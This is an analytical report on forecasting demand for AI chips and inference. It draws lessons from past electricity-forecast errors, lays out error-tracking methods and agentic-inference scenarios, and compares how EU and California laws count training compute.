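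### Shortage or glut

By mid-2026 there was good evidence of a memory chip shortage. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, because manufacturers moved most of their production to AI and server products. Little new factory capacity will arrive before 2027 or 2028, and managers at SK hynix, a leading maker, have warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

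Anthropic also leased the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for itself, for about $1.25 billion a month. The data centre has more than 200,000 AI chips, so the price is up to $8.60 per chip-hour. Matsuoka's cost formula gives about $2.76 an hour for a new GB300, including the purchase price. The lease may cover things his formula omits, but a company with easy access to chips would be unlikely to pay three times their cost. A shortage would also explain Zhu's finding that quality-adjusted prices stopped falling in the first half of 2026, though his margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate fall.

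The same lease is also evidence against a shortage, because xAI had chips to spare. Meta is also setting up a business to rent out computing power, and Matsuoka reads both moves as signs that two of the largest buyers expect to need less than they ordered. At the least, they mean that some companies had too few chips while others had more than they needed, which a worldwide total cannot show.

Matsuoka's main argument for a glut looks ahead to 2029. He expects announced plans to raise installed capacity 2.6-fold by then (over three years, unlike Li's 2.6-fold growth in one) and the data that chips must move per token to fall 30% a year. His results follow from

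utilisation in 2029 = (g × 0.7)³ ÷ 2.6

where g is the yearly growth in tokens. If tokens grow 1.5-fold a year, the chips are only 45% busy in 2029. Twofold growth keeps them full, and at 2.5-fold demand is twice what they can serve. Efficiency shifts the threshold. Techniques for compressing stored context are close to their theoretical limit, and if the yearly saving dropped to 15%, tokens would have to grow only about 1.6-fold a year to keep the chips 90% busy.

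Capacity is the least reliable input. Announced plans imply growth of under 40% a year, but raw compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If that pace continued for three years, tokens would have to grow about 3.7-fold a year to keep the chips full. The latest figures put growth in tokens served at 4- to 7-fold a year, which would be enough, though only just at the low end, but Matsuoka's estimate of growth in underlying demand, 2- to 3-fold a year, would be too slow.

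Chip makers would probably cut production before a gap of that size opened, but companies order data centres and memory factories years in advance. A buyer who orders chips in 2026 for delivery in 2028 has to forecast three or more years of demand growth, and an error of one unit in the yearly growth rate is enough to turn a shortage into a glut.

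## How far off past demand forecasts were

Electric utilities have also planned for more growth than occurred. The best-known case involves the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a utility association that has published its members' combined forecasts since 1974. In 1977 its members expected demand to grow 5.7% a year for ten years, but growth in the 1980s was closer to 3%, according to NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*. Demand rises 74% in ten years at the first rate and 34% at the second, so a utility that planned for the first would have prepared for about 30% too much demand.

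The members lowered their forecast almost every year, to 4.0% in 1980, 2.8% in 1983 and 2.2% in 1985. On a chart, each new forecast line rises less steeply than the one before, so the lines spread out like a fan, and economists call the chart the NERC fan. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that the economy slowed unexpectedly and that forecasters either expected the high electricity prices of the 1970s to fall or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response.

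After 1987 the bias reversed. Demand slightly exceeded the forecasts, and utilities raised them only a little each time. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, points out that many utilities had a reason to forecast low, since a modest underestimate reduced the pressure from regulators to commit to new power stations. NERC later conceded that it had substantially underestimated demand (*Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*, Oil & Gas Journal). A planner who had lowered NERC's forecasts to correct for the overestimates of the 1970s would have made these later errors worse.

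### Twelve western utilities

A more recent study, *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), compared the main forecasts in plans that twelve utilities in the western United States filed between 2003 and 2007 with actual sales up to 2014. This gave seven to eleven years of data for each utility. The study subtracted from these forecasts the savings that each utility expected from its energy-efficiency programmes, because actual sales already reflect those savings.

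Eleven of the twelve utilities overestimated their sales. Carvallo and colleagues added up each utility's yearly errors and divided the sum by its actual sales. The results ranged from 19% too high at Portland General Electric to 2% too low at NorthWestern Energy, with an average of 8% too high. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so it shows bias better than it shows the size of a typical year's error. The utilities had expected sales to grow between 0.6% and 2.6% a year, but sales shrank at half of them.

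The 2008 recession explains much of this, but any ten-year forecast period is likely to include a recession. The utilities were also slow to adjust. Avista, which serves parts of the Pacific Northwest, assumed in both its 2009 and 2011 plans that the recession would end by 2011, but it did not report a recovery in local jobs and population until 2015. Other utilities lowered their forecasts in successive plans and still forecast too much growth, much as NERC's members had done thirty years earlier.

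More complex models were only slightly more accurate. Carvallo and colleagues rated the complexity of eleven of the utilities' methods. The three most complex had an average absolute error of 4%, the three simplest 7%, and the five of intermediate complexity 10%. NorthWestern had one of the simplest models and one of the smallest errors. The later journal version, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), calls the relation between complexity and accuracy mild, and eleven cases could not support a stronger claim.

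They conclude that utilities should put planning for uncertain demand ahead of building more complex models. Most of the utilities had calculated high and low cases, but few had worked out what they would do if one of those cases came true. Together, the utilities added about as much generating capacity as they had planned, even though demand fell well short of their forecasts. Projected costs also varied far more between the high and low cases than between the supply plans the utilities were comparing. Buyers of AI chips could make the same mistake if they test a low-demand case but have no way to cancel or delay an order.

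### Forecasts of computing's electricity use

An early forecast of the internet's electricity use started from an estimate of current use that was too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet had used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and would use 50% in 2008, according to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. This is the coal industry claim that McKibben quotes, though he gives the date as 2020. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data and cut his estimate of current use by a factor of about eight, which would make it 1%.

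Dividing Huber and Mills's 50% forecast by eight as well still gives about 6%. US data centres used 1.8% of the country's electricity in 2014. Data centres are only part of the internet's equipment, but Huber and Mills had evidently overestimated growth too. They could have found reason for doubt in national statistics. Koomey notes in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* that electricity use grew more slowly between 1996 and 2000 than in the previous four years, even though the economy grew faster.

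The Berkeley laboratory has also missed turning points in data centre electricity use. Its *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi, 2025) describes the trend that each of the laboratory's three major reports on US data centres started from. Electricity use had doubled in the five years before the 2007 report, which raised the prospect of another doubling by 2011. Instead, use stayed nearly flat from 2008 to 2014 as companies moved their computing into large, efficient facilities.

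Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2016 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* projected that US data center energy use would grow only 4% between 2014 and 2020. It had grown about 27% by 2018, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). None of the 2016 scenarios allowed for servers built for AI, and actual use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of them.

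In 2024 the laboratory forecast that US data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. Eighteen months later, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated that they had used 192 TWh in 2024. This was at the low end of the earlier range for that year, mainly because fewer AI chips had shipped than market analysts had first reported. The report's central forecast for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the old range.

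The analysts' chip forecasts changed more than the electricity figures did. Smith and colleagues compared successive releases of the data they buy and found that the analysts had cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by up to half. But during 2025 the analysts substantially raised their forecasts of revenue from the same chips, because manufacturers were moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. Whether demand appeared to be rising or falling therefore depended on whether a forecaster counted dollars or chips.

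Utilities often start their forecasts of data-centre load from developers' requests for power, and Shehabi and colleagues warn that counting projects that have not yet chosen a power provider leads to overestimates. Suppose a developer wants to build one 300-megawatt data centre and asks three utilities for a connection. Together, their forecasts would include 900 megawatts. If developers finish half of such projects, and a finished data centre draws half of the power requested, the expected load is 75 megawatts, a twelfth of that total.

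The second of the two halves in that example is realistic, since Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity. The first is invented, and planners will not know the true share until they have followed a batch of requests for several years. Experience with factories suggests that the errors will mostly be overestimates. Some of the western utilities reported that industrial customers tell them about plans to arrive or expand but rarely about plans to close.

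### How to keep a record

A forecast-error record needs a measure that treats high and low forecasts alike. Percentages do not, because a forecast of twice the actual figure is 100% too high and a forecast of half the actual figure is only 50% too low. The log error solves this:

e = ln(forecast ÷ actual)

The log error is +0.69 for a forecast twice as high as the outcome and −0.69 for a forecast half as high. The average of the log errors is the bias, and their standard deviation measures their spread. A forecaster should calculate both separately for each horizon (the time between a forecast and the date it is for), because errors grow as the horizon gets longer.

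If a forecast assumes steady growth by a factor of g a year and actual growth is G a year, the log error after h years is

e = ln(starting figure used ÷ true starting figure) + h × ln(g ÷ G)

The second term explains why the electricity industry could survive its forecasting errors. If planners forecast 3% growth a year and demand grows 2%, the forecast is 10% too high after ten years. If a company forecasts that token use will triple each year and it grows fivefold, the forecast is 4.6 times too low after three years.

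Errors in the starting estimate matter as well. Berkeley's 2016 report put data-centre electricity use in 2014 at 70 TWh, but the laboratory later revised that to about 60, so the projection started about 17% too high. It then underestimated growth, and by 2018 the two errors had nearly cancelled. The projected figure of about 72 TWh was only 5% below the revised estimate of 76, so checking the 2018 figure alone would have made the method look accurate.

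Each entry in the record should therefore include the starting figure as well as the forecast, its range, the exact definition of the quantity and the source used to check it. It should also include the conditions the forecaster assumed. When critics accused NERC of consistently underestimating growth, a reader replied in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* that NERC's forecasts assume average weather at the peak, while recorded peaks reflect the actual weather. For token forecasts, the equivalent conditions are price, model mix and context length.

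A record of past forecasts should also include a simple baseline forecast. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) tested whether NERC's forecasters should have done better by comparing them with simple, well-established statistical models. For tokens, the baseline could be last year's growth rate continued for another year. An end-use model that can't beat this baseline over several forecasts may still help to explain demand, but its record doesn't justify a narrower forecast range.

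### AI forecasts that can now be checked

Few published forecasts of AI use or spending are specific enough to check, and fewer still have reached their target dates. The table includes one forecast that actual use appears to have exceeded before its target date, and the 2016 data-centre projection, which was wrong partly because of AI.

| Forecast | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
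| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, first quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI) | Under 2 months | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | −0.01 |
| Anthropic's growth, first quarter of 2026 (its own plan) | 1 quarter | 1.8× (10× a year) | 3.0× (80× a year) | −0.52 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (median of 421 people) | 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.64 |
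| US data-centre electricity, 2018 (Berkeley, 2016) | 2 years | About 72 TWh | 76 TWh | −0.05 |
| Tokens in 2028 (Dell) | Not yet due | About 57 quadrillion a year | About 160 quadrillion a year by May 2026 | −1.0 so far |

Stewart reports a near-perfect forecast of capital spending. Epoch AI made it in February, when the quarter was about half over, so it is weak evidence of how accurate year-ahead forecasts are.

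Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the survey that produced the revenue forecast. Most participants were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts of test scores in software, mathematics and AI research were mostly close, but they underestimated revenue by almost half, even though many expected AI to improve quickly.

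The log error in the survey's median forecast has two causes of roughly equal size. The survey gave starting revenue as $4.7 billion, relying on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. This accounts for −0.31 of the error. The median forecast also implied 3.4-fold growth from the starting figure, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold, which accounts for the other −0.33. Public token totals may be off by a factor of two, so a token forecast could start with a larger error than the survey did.

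I/O Fund's *AI token demand shattering forecasts* reports that Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but that its revenue and use grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Tenfold growth over a year is 1.8-fold growth in a quarter, and 80-fold growth over a year is threefold growth in a quarter, so the forecast was about 40% too low after three months. Calling this an eightfold miss would be misleading because growth has not yet continued at that rate for a full year.

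The Dell figure is the least certain. I/O Fund writes that Google's 38.4 quadrillion tokens a year would be 67% of Dell's forecast for 2028, which implies a forecast of about 57 quadrillion. Exponential View's total for all providers in May 2026 was nearly three times that, and even half that total would exceed the forecast. Dell may have left out some kinds of token, such as those in search summaries.

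The table's forecasts of money and usage were all too low, except the one made midway through the quarter it covered. Forecasts of physical quantities from the same period were often too high. Analysts halved the 2030 chip counts, and data-centre electricity use came in at the bottom of its forecast range. Scaling up a chip forecast to match the revenue misses would have made it less accurate.

Some well-known forecasts were inaccurate overall even though some of their inputs were accurate. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander on models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who tried to estimate when developers could afford enough computing to train far more capable AI. Both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but were far too low on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better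 methods reduce the compute needed. That rate turned out to be about 200% a year. An end-use model also multiplies its inputs, so forecasters need to record each input's error separately.

Other reviews grade only whether forecasts were right or wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks eight predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AI to match human ability across most work by 2027. The review rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report is unusually open about its misses, but a planner can't use counts of hits and misses to work out how wide a forecast range should be.

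### Did Epoch AI's capacity estimate hold up?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. In November, Li reported that it had grown 4.6-fold over the past year. If the May estimate is treated as a forecast and Li's figure as the outcome, the estimate was 26% too low after a year. But Epoch AI also reported in November that the chips' total speed at low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold, which would make the May estimate 31% too high.

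Neither comparison is a fair test. The May estimate was for one model, Kimi K2.6, and followed the long-run trend in arithmetic speed. Li's index covers a single year and also counts memory and the links between chips. The 2.6-fold figure is a closer match to the May estimate because it also measures arithmetic.

A proper check of the May trend would apply the same method, model and context length to the chips sold by the end of 2026. If the trend held, the estimate at 25,000 input tokens should rise from 6 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 to about 20 billion. Until somebody does that calculation, the trend should count as unresolved.

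### From past errors to a new range

Once a record has enough entries for a given horizon, setting the range around a new forecast F is simple. If b is the bias, s the standard deviation of the log errors, and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, about 80% of outcomes should fall between

F × exp(−b − 1.28 × s) and F × exp(−b + 1.28 × s)

The twelve western utilities' forecast errors have a bias of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Applying these errors to a similar utility's forecast of 100 TWh in total sales over the next several years would give a range of 86 to 99 TWh, with the original forecast just above it.

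NERC's ranges show how forecasters can understate uncertainty when they don't account for their past errors. In 1992, NERC gave an 80% chance that peak demand would grow between 0.7% and 2.9% a year, a range of about 14% either way by 2001. Hudson objected that NERC had projected 4% growth only a decade earlier, which would have put demand well outside the new range. That forecast is an odd test of the range because it had turned out to be wrong. Past errors are a better test, and the roughly 30% error from 1977 was about twice the 14% margin.

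For agents, the forecast range depends mainly on whether one year's error carries over into the next. Suppose the log error of a one-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, a little less than the size of the revenue miss. The 80% range is then a factor of 1.9 either way. If the growth errors are independent from year to year, some cancel, and the range after three years is a factor of 3 either way. If the forecaster gets the growth rate wrong in the same direction every year, the errors add up and the factor is 6.8.

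Electricity forecasts by NERC's members and the western utilities missed in the same direction for years, which supports the second assumption. Tokens served have recently grown 4 to 7 times a year. The midpoint on a log scale, about 5.3 times a year, gives growth of roughly 150 times over three years. A factor of 6.8 either way makes that 22 to 1,000 times, equivalent to 2.8 to 10 times a year. The standard deviation behind this range is a guess, but the range is close to the one between Matsuoka's estimate and Epoch AI's, so a planner has little reason to rule out either.

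The record is short and the field is changing fast, which limits what we can learn from past errors. The twelve utilities are not twelve independent tests, because they all went through the same recession, and most of the AI forecasts in the table cover the same two years of rapid growth. The direction of error can also change. NERC's bias reversed within about a decade, and the Berkeley laboratory's turning points came in opposite directions. A bias correction based on 2025 and 2026 could push forecasts the wrong way if customers start to cut back in 2027.

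Past errors are a safer guide to how wide a forecast's range should be than to which direction it will miss. Forecasters can leave b at zero until the same bias has appeared under different conditions, and treat the errors seen so far as a minimum for s, since the record contains no AI downturn. For events with no precedent in the record, planners need scenarios rather than a wider range. Shehabi considers forecasts of three to four years workable because planners can base them on chip orders and buildings under construction, but calls anything longer "anyone's guess". However, orders show what suppliers will deliver, and customers could want much more or much less than that.

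A track record accumulates faster for short-range forecasts. A forecaster who starts in January 2027 and makes forecasts every quarter would have twelve one-quarter errors by the end of 2029, but only three one-year errors that don't overlap and one three-year error. Chip buyers need the three-year forecast most, and they will have to set its range largely from the errors in shorter forecasts and in other industries' forecasts.

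## Scenario planning for agentic inference

A forecast that token use will grow between 22-fold and 1,000-fold in three years is too wide for a chip buyer to act on, because an order that suits the bottom of the range would be far too small for the top. In scenario planning, the planner instead lists the drivers of demand, sets aside those that are already fairly certain, such as chip factories under construction, and combines the uncertain ones into a few consistent cases. The planner then looks for investments that work reasonably well in every case and decides in advance which observations would show which case is unfolding.

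### How utilities took it up

*Briefing on Power Planning Under Uncertainty* (Eckman, 2014) reports that until the early 1980s, utilities in the Pacific Northwest planned power stations around a single forecast of the most likely demand. The stations took 10 to 15 years to build. One forecast was 3,700 average megawatts too high after only five years, which is about as much as four large nuclear reactors produce running continuously. Customers paid for the surplus. Over five years, the wholesale price charged by the region's federal power supplier rose 418% after inflation.

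The region then got a new planning council. In *The Path Along the Ridge*, a discussion paper for the council, Lee named demand as one of its critical uncertainties. The council's first plan, in 1983, replaced the single forecast with four, ranging from low to high growth.

It also changed how the region would build power plants. The Northwest Power Planning Council's *1991 Northwest Conservation and Electric Power Plan* (1991) explains that siting, licensing and designing a coal plant took four years of an eleven-year project but cost only $24 per kilowatt, compared with $1,325 for construction. A utility could finish these steps early and build only if demand grew enough. The council called this an option, after the contracts developers buy on land, and estimated that deciding in two steps could save the region $700 million.

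The council calculated that saving itself, and regulations were an obstacle because utilities couldn't recover the early costs until a plant was running. Eckman adds that options later became less valuable as smaller plants with shorter lead times became available. Planning for a range also didn't prevent the opposite mistake. In the mid-1990s, electricity on the market was cheap and rain was plentiful, so the region came to rely too much on market purchases, and customers' rates rose when market prices rose sharply.

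Southern California Edison, a large utility, turned to scenarios after reviewing two decades of its own forecasts (Mobasheri, Orren and Sioshansi, 1989, *Scenario Planning at Southern California Edison*). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scenario Planning at Southern California Edison* describes how the company first listed the factors affecting its need for power, including fuel prices, economic growth, environmental rules and customers generating their own electricity. It then wrote 45 scenarios and cut them to twelve, which ranged from 5,000 megawatts below its base forecast to 5,000 above. In the "economic boom" scenario, economic growth accounted for 3,000 of the extra 5,000 megawatts.

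Edison then listed what it could do quickly. In a boom, it could bring 900 megawatts out of standby, buy 2,000 from other companies and gain 500 by managing customers' demand. That total of 3,400 megawatts would leave it 1,600 short, so it looked for projects it could build fast. In a bust, it could cut 1,500 megawatts by putting plants on standby and 1,050 through demand management, about half of the fall.

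Planners can skip this last step and still say they use scenarios. Giraldez and colleagues report that most utilities now produce low, medium and high cases by changing several inputs together, but that some prefer a wide range between the cases because it can justify many different purchases. Such a wide range doesn't help planners choose among those purchases. Bloyer and Bull describe a stricter procedure at the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal power supplier in the Northwest. Staff wrote widely different scenarios and several strategies, then used a planning model to test how each strategy affected costs.

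### Published scenarios for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has four cases for global data centre electricity use. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives the 2035 figures, and the Base Case figure follows from the others.

| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and suppliers overcome shortages | Over 1,700 TWh |
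| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as the Base Case, but more efficient software, hardware and buildings | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supplies | About 700 TWh |

The highest case is only 2.4 times the lowest after ten years, partly because the totals include ordinary computing, which still uses about half of the electricity in 2030. The IEA also builds its cases from expected server shipments, so manufacturing constraints limit the high case. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) cites an estimate that memory production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what the Base Case already assumes. The Lift-Off Case has therefore moved closer to the Base Case in the near term, despite booming investment. After 2030, the shortages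 should ease and the cases should spread apart.

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. This helps grid planners, but the IEA's scenarios don't include tokens or agents as variables, so they can't show whether the total would change if agents behaved differently.

### Matsuoka's solvency band

Matsuoka's formula for how busy chips will be in 2029, after 2.6-fold growth in capacity, can also be solved for g, the yearly growth in tokens at which companies recover the cost of their chips. If the data that chips must move per token falls by a share e each year, keeping them 90% busy requires

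(g × (1 − e))³ = 0.9 × 2.6, so g = 1.33 ÷ (1 − e)

With e at 15%, 30% and 45%, g is 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4, which gives his band of 1.6 to 2.4 times a year.

If growth stays below the band, chips sit idle and their owners can't recover what they paid. Companies that bought while memory was expensive lose the most. If growth rises above the band, demand exceeds capacity and owners recover the price of even the most expensive chips. Within the band, the result depends on how fast efficiency improves and whether providers can keep charging much more for the best models than for the cheap ones.

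Matsuoka turns this into five scenarios, to which he gives probabilities:

- **Rotating landlords (25%).** Growth is near the threshold, and companies whose older chips are already paid off set prices and rent capacity to AI developers.
- **Crash (25%).** Tokens grow less than 1.7-fold a year, or prices for the best models follow cheap ones down. A large developer has to restructure or merge, and memory makers are left with a glut.
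- **Absorption (20%).** Tokens grow at least 2.5-fold a year, and agents use everything that companies build.
- **Value moves to software (18%).** Models become interchangeable, and the profit goes to the systems that coordinate them.
- **Geopolitical split (12%).** Governments restrict the export of model weights, and separate markets form.

One of his comparisons understates the strength of demand because it allows for efficiency twice. He reduces recent token growth of 4–7 times a year to 2.5–5 times to allow for efficiency, then compares the result with a band that already allows for it. The adjusted growth should be compared with a threshold of 1.33 times a year, whatever the value of e, so growth in mid-2026 was further above the threshold than he suggests.

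Matsuoka also projects four paths for demand. In the best, token growth starts at sixfold a year and slows to twofold by 2030, and demand reaches twenty times the planned capacity by 2031. In the worst, growth starts at 2.5-fold and fades to 1.2-fold or less while efficiency improves 40% a year, and demand on the chips peaks in 2027. All four paths hold capacity at announced plans, so they show the size of the mismatch that investors would respond to but don't predict that it will last.

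### A worked set of cases

A scenario set for agents can use the drivers from the end-use model:

growth in compute = adoption × tasks per user × tokens per task ÷ efficiency gain

Each term is a yearly growth factor. The efficiency gain is the factor by which compute per token falls, for example through better caching or smaller models. It should leave out faster chips, which belong in the supply estimate. The numbers below are illustrative.

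| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Tasks per user | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tokens per task | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Growth in tokens | 1.9 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Efficiency gain | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Growth in compute | 0.9 | 3 | 8 |
| Compute after two and a half years | 0.85 times | 16 times | 180 times |

In the middle case, token use grows at a rate near the bottom of the latest range of 4 to 7 times a year. In the high case, agents spread to most office work and start many more tasks by themselves. In the low case, companies cut how much agents read and send routine work to small models. As a result, agents need less compute in 2029 than at the end of 2026, even though they process nearly five times as many tokens.

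The numbers within a case also have to be consistent. If providers pass on the whole efficiency gain, the price per token in the low case halves every year. With an elasticity near one, that alone would roughly double token use, but tokens grow only 1.9-fold. The low case therefore requires that new users and new kinds of work add nothing to spending, as would happen if employers froze their AI budgets. That is plausible in a recession or after disappointing results, but it would be a sharp change from 2026.

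The high case, a 180-fold increase in agents' compute use, runs into the limits of chip supply. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will be 21 times as large after two and a half years. It would be 45 times as large at the past year's 4.6-fold rate, and 11 times as large at the 2.6-fold rate of raw compute. If chips are fully busy at the start and agents keep the same share of them, agents could use only about 21 times as much compute at the 3.4-fold rate. Even if they tripled their share by displacing other work, the limit would be about 64 times.

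With the cap in place, the middle and high cases differ much less in compute used (16 times against 21) than in compute demanded, because most of the extra demand in the high case goes unserved. If supply grew at the lowest of the three rates, it would fall short of demand in the middle case too.

### Choosing investments that hold up

Suppose a provider runs agents on 1,000 chips at the end of 2026. By mid-2029 it would need 850 equivalent chips in the low case, 16,000 in the middle case, and as many as it could get in the high case. If it ordered 16,000 now and the low case followed, about 95% of them would be idle.

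The Northwest's two-step approach would mean committing first to whatever takes longest and costs least. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years for grid connections in many places and two to three years for transformers. In Matsuoka's cost model, chips make up two-thirds of a system's cost, and the building, networking and other equipment make up the rest. A provider that secures land and power early but orders chips in batches keeps most of its money uncommitted. It can also lease out spare capacity while keeping the right to take it back, as the Northwest council proposed selling surplus power that the region could recall.

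Matsuoka sets out a staged plan for a company designing its own chip and building a data centre for it. At four points, the company checks demand, memory contracts and chip performance before spending the next large sum. At the second, in late 2026, it would go ahead only if paid token use was growing at least 1.8-fold a year and revenue was also growing. He estimates that the stages cut the chance of losing the money invested from 41% to about 24%. These figures are judgements, but the reasoning is sound because most of the spending comes after early signs of a crash would be visible.

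During a memory shortage, a buyer who waits to order chips may get none, a risk the Northwest council did not face with licences. Cheap options can also cause delays if everyone takes them. In Texas, requests for grid connections by large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these requests are for projects that will never be built, and they delay the real ones.

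### Signs of each case

Prices and rationing distinguish the middle and high cases better than token counts do, because token counts grow at similar rates in both. In the high case, chip capacity grows 3.4-fold and efficiency 1.5-fold a year, so providers could serve about 5 times as many tokens each year, compared with 4.5 times in the middle case.

| Sign | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
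| Growth in tokens served, per year | Under 2 times | About 4.5 times | About 5 times, limited by chips |
| Revenue from agents | Flat or falling | About triples each year | Grows faster than compute |
| Prices of the best models | Deep cuts | Fall gradually | Steady or rising |
| Quotas and waiting times | Providers relax them | Little change | Providers tighten them |
| Memory chip prices | Fall as new factories open | Ease slowly | Keep rising |
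| Data centres planned for 2028 and 2029 | Owners cancel or lease them out | Go ahead | Owners expand them |

Matsuoka's warning sign of a crash is two quarters in a row in which tokens grow less than 1.7-fold a year while developers cut prices for their best models towards those of cheap ones. The low case here would not meet the first condition, because tokens grow 1.9-fold. With compute per token halving every year, his formula gives a threshold of about 2.7. A planner therefore needs to track efficiency as well as tokens, or watch revenue, which stalls in the low case even though tokens nearly double.

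Evidence up to late 2026 counts against the low case. The number of tokens served is growing by a factor of 4 to 7 a year, memory is scarce, and quality-adjusted prices stopped falling in the first half of the year. These trends and conditions are consistent with both the middle and high cases. Better data on refused requests would help most in distinguishing between the two.

### Whether to attach probabilities

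Planners disagree about whether each scenario should have a probability. The IEA gives none for its cases, but the Northwest council's model assigned a probability to each rate of load growth from 0.8% to 4.0% a year and tested its strategies against many combinations of growth, fuel prices and other conditions.

The main reason to assign probabilities to scenarios is that the choice between strategies often depends on them. Paying to prepare for the high case, for example, makes sense only if that case is fairly likely. A planner who refuses to give probabilities may still act as if every case were equally likely, or treat the middle one as the forecast. Probabilities also let others check the planner's record later.

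The Missouri Office of the Public Counsel, which represents utility customers, quotes the analyst David Boonin's view that the purpose of scenarios is to show how particular solutions perform in very different futures. On that view, a planner wants a strategy that is acceptable in every scenario and doesn't need to know which scenario is most likely. Precise numbers can also look better supported than they are. Giraldez and colleagues report that more large utilities are using probabilities, but only where the people relying on those probabilities trust the inputs.

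Over five rounds of revision, Matsuoka raised the probability of the crash scenario from 15% to 30%, then lowered it to 25% after reviewers objected that a few weeks of new data could not justify the higher figure. He credits OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 with comments that tempered the probabilities, and he built the models with Anthropic's Claude, so products of two companies that the study assesses helped to shape it. He also says that the geopolitical split could happen within several of the other scenarios, so the five aren't mutually exclusive and their probabilities shouldn't simply add up to 100%.

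The choice of weights affects his results. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the crash scenario to the absorption scenario would lower the chip designer's chance of loss from 41% to 34%.

Planners can often settle a decision without agreeing on a scenario's probability, by calculating the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a provider can reserve extra chips for 2029 for a fee of $10 million, and the reservation would save it $50 million in the high case and nothing otherwise. The fee is worth paying if the high case has more than a 20% chance. Two planners who put the chance at 30% and 60% would both pay it. If they put it at 15% and 25%, they would disagree about the reservation and would have to examine their reasons more closely.

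## Laws that use training compute as their threshold

Lawmakers have mostly avoided forecasting how much customers will run AI models by basing rules on training compute, which a developer knows before anyone uses the model. The main thresholds, above which a law's duties begin, differ by a factor of ten, and the laws don't all count the same computations toward the total.

### What each law counts

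The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also argue to the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

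The Act counts compute from every activity meant to improve the model before deployment. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, quotes the passage that names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training, so a developer has to count the inference used to generate it. Inference for customers happens after deployment and doesn't count.

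*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classes the EU threshold as silent on inference. That is true of the number itself, but the Commission may also designate a model below it, and the Act's criteria for doing so include how many businesses and individuals use the model. The Act presumes a large impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. However, this counts customers, and one customer may run a single agent or a hundred thousand.

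California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology, the legal definition includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into running the model, so California also counts some inference during training. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

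Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 on running an older model to write training text. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's counting method and 8 × 10^25 under a narrow reading of California's. The model would therefore be above a 10^26 threshold by the first count and below it by the second.

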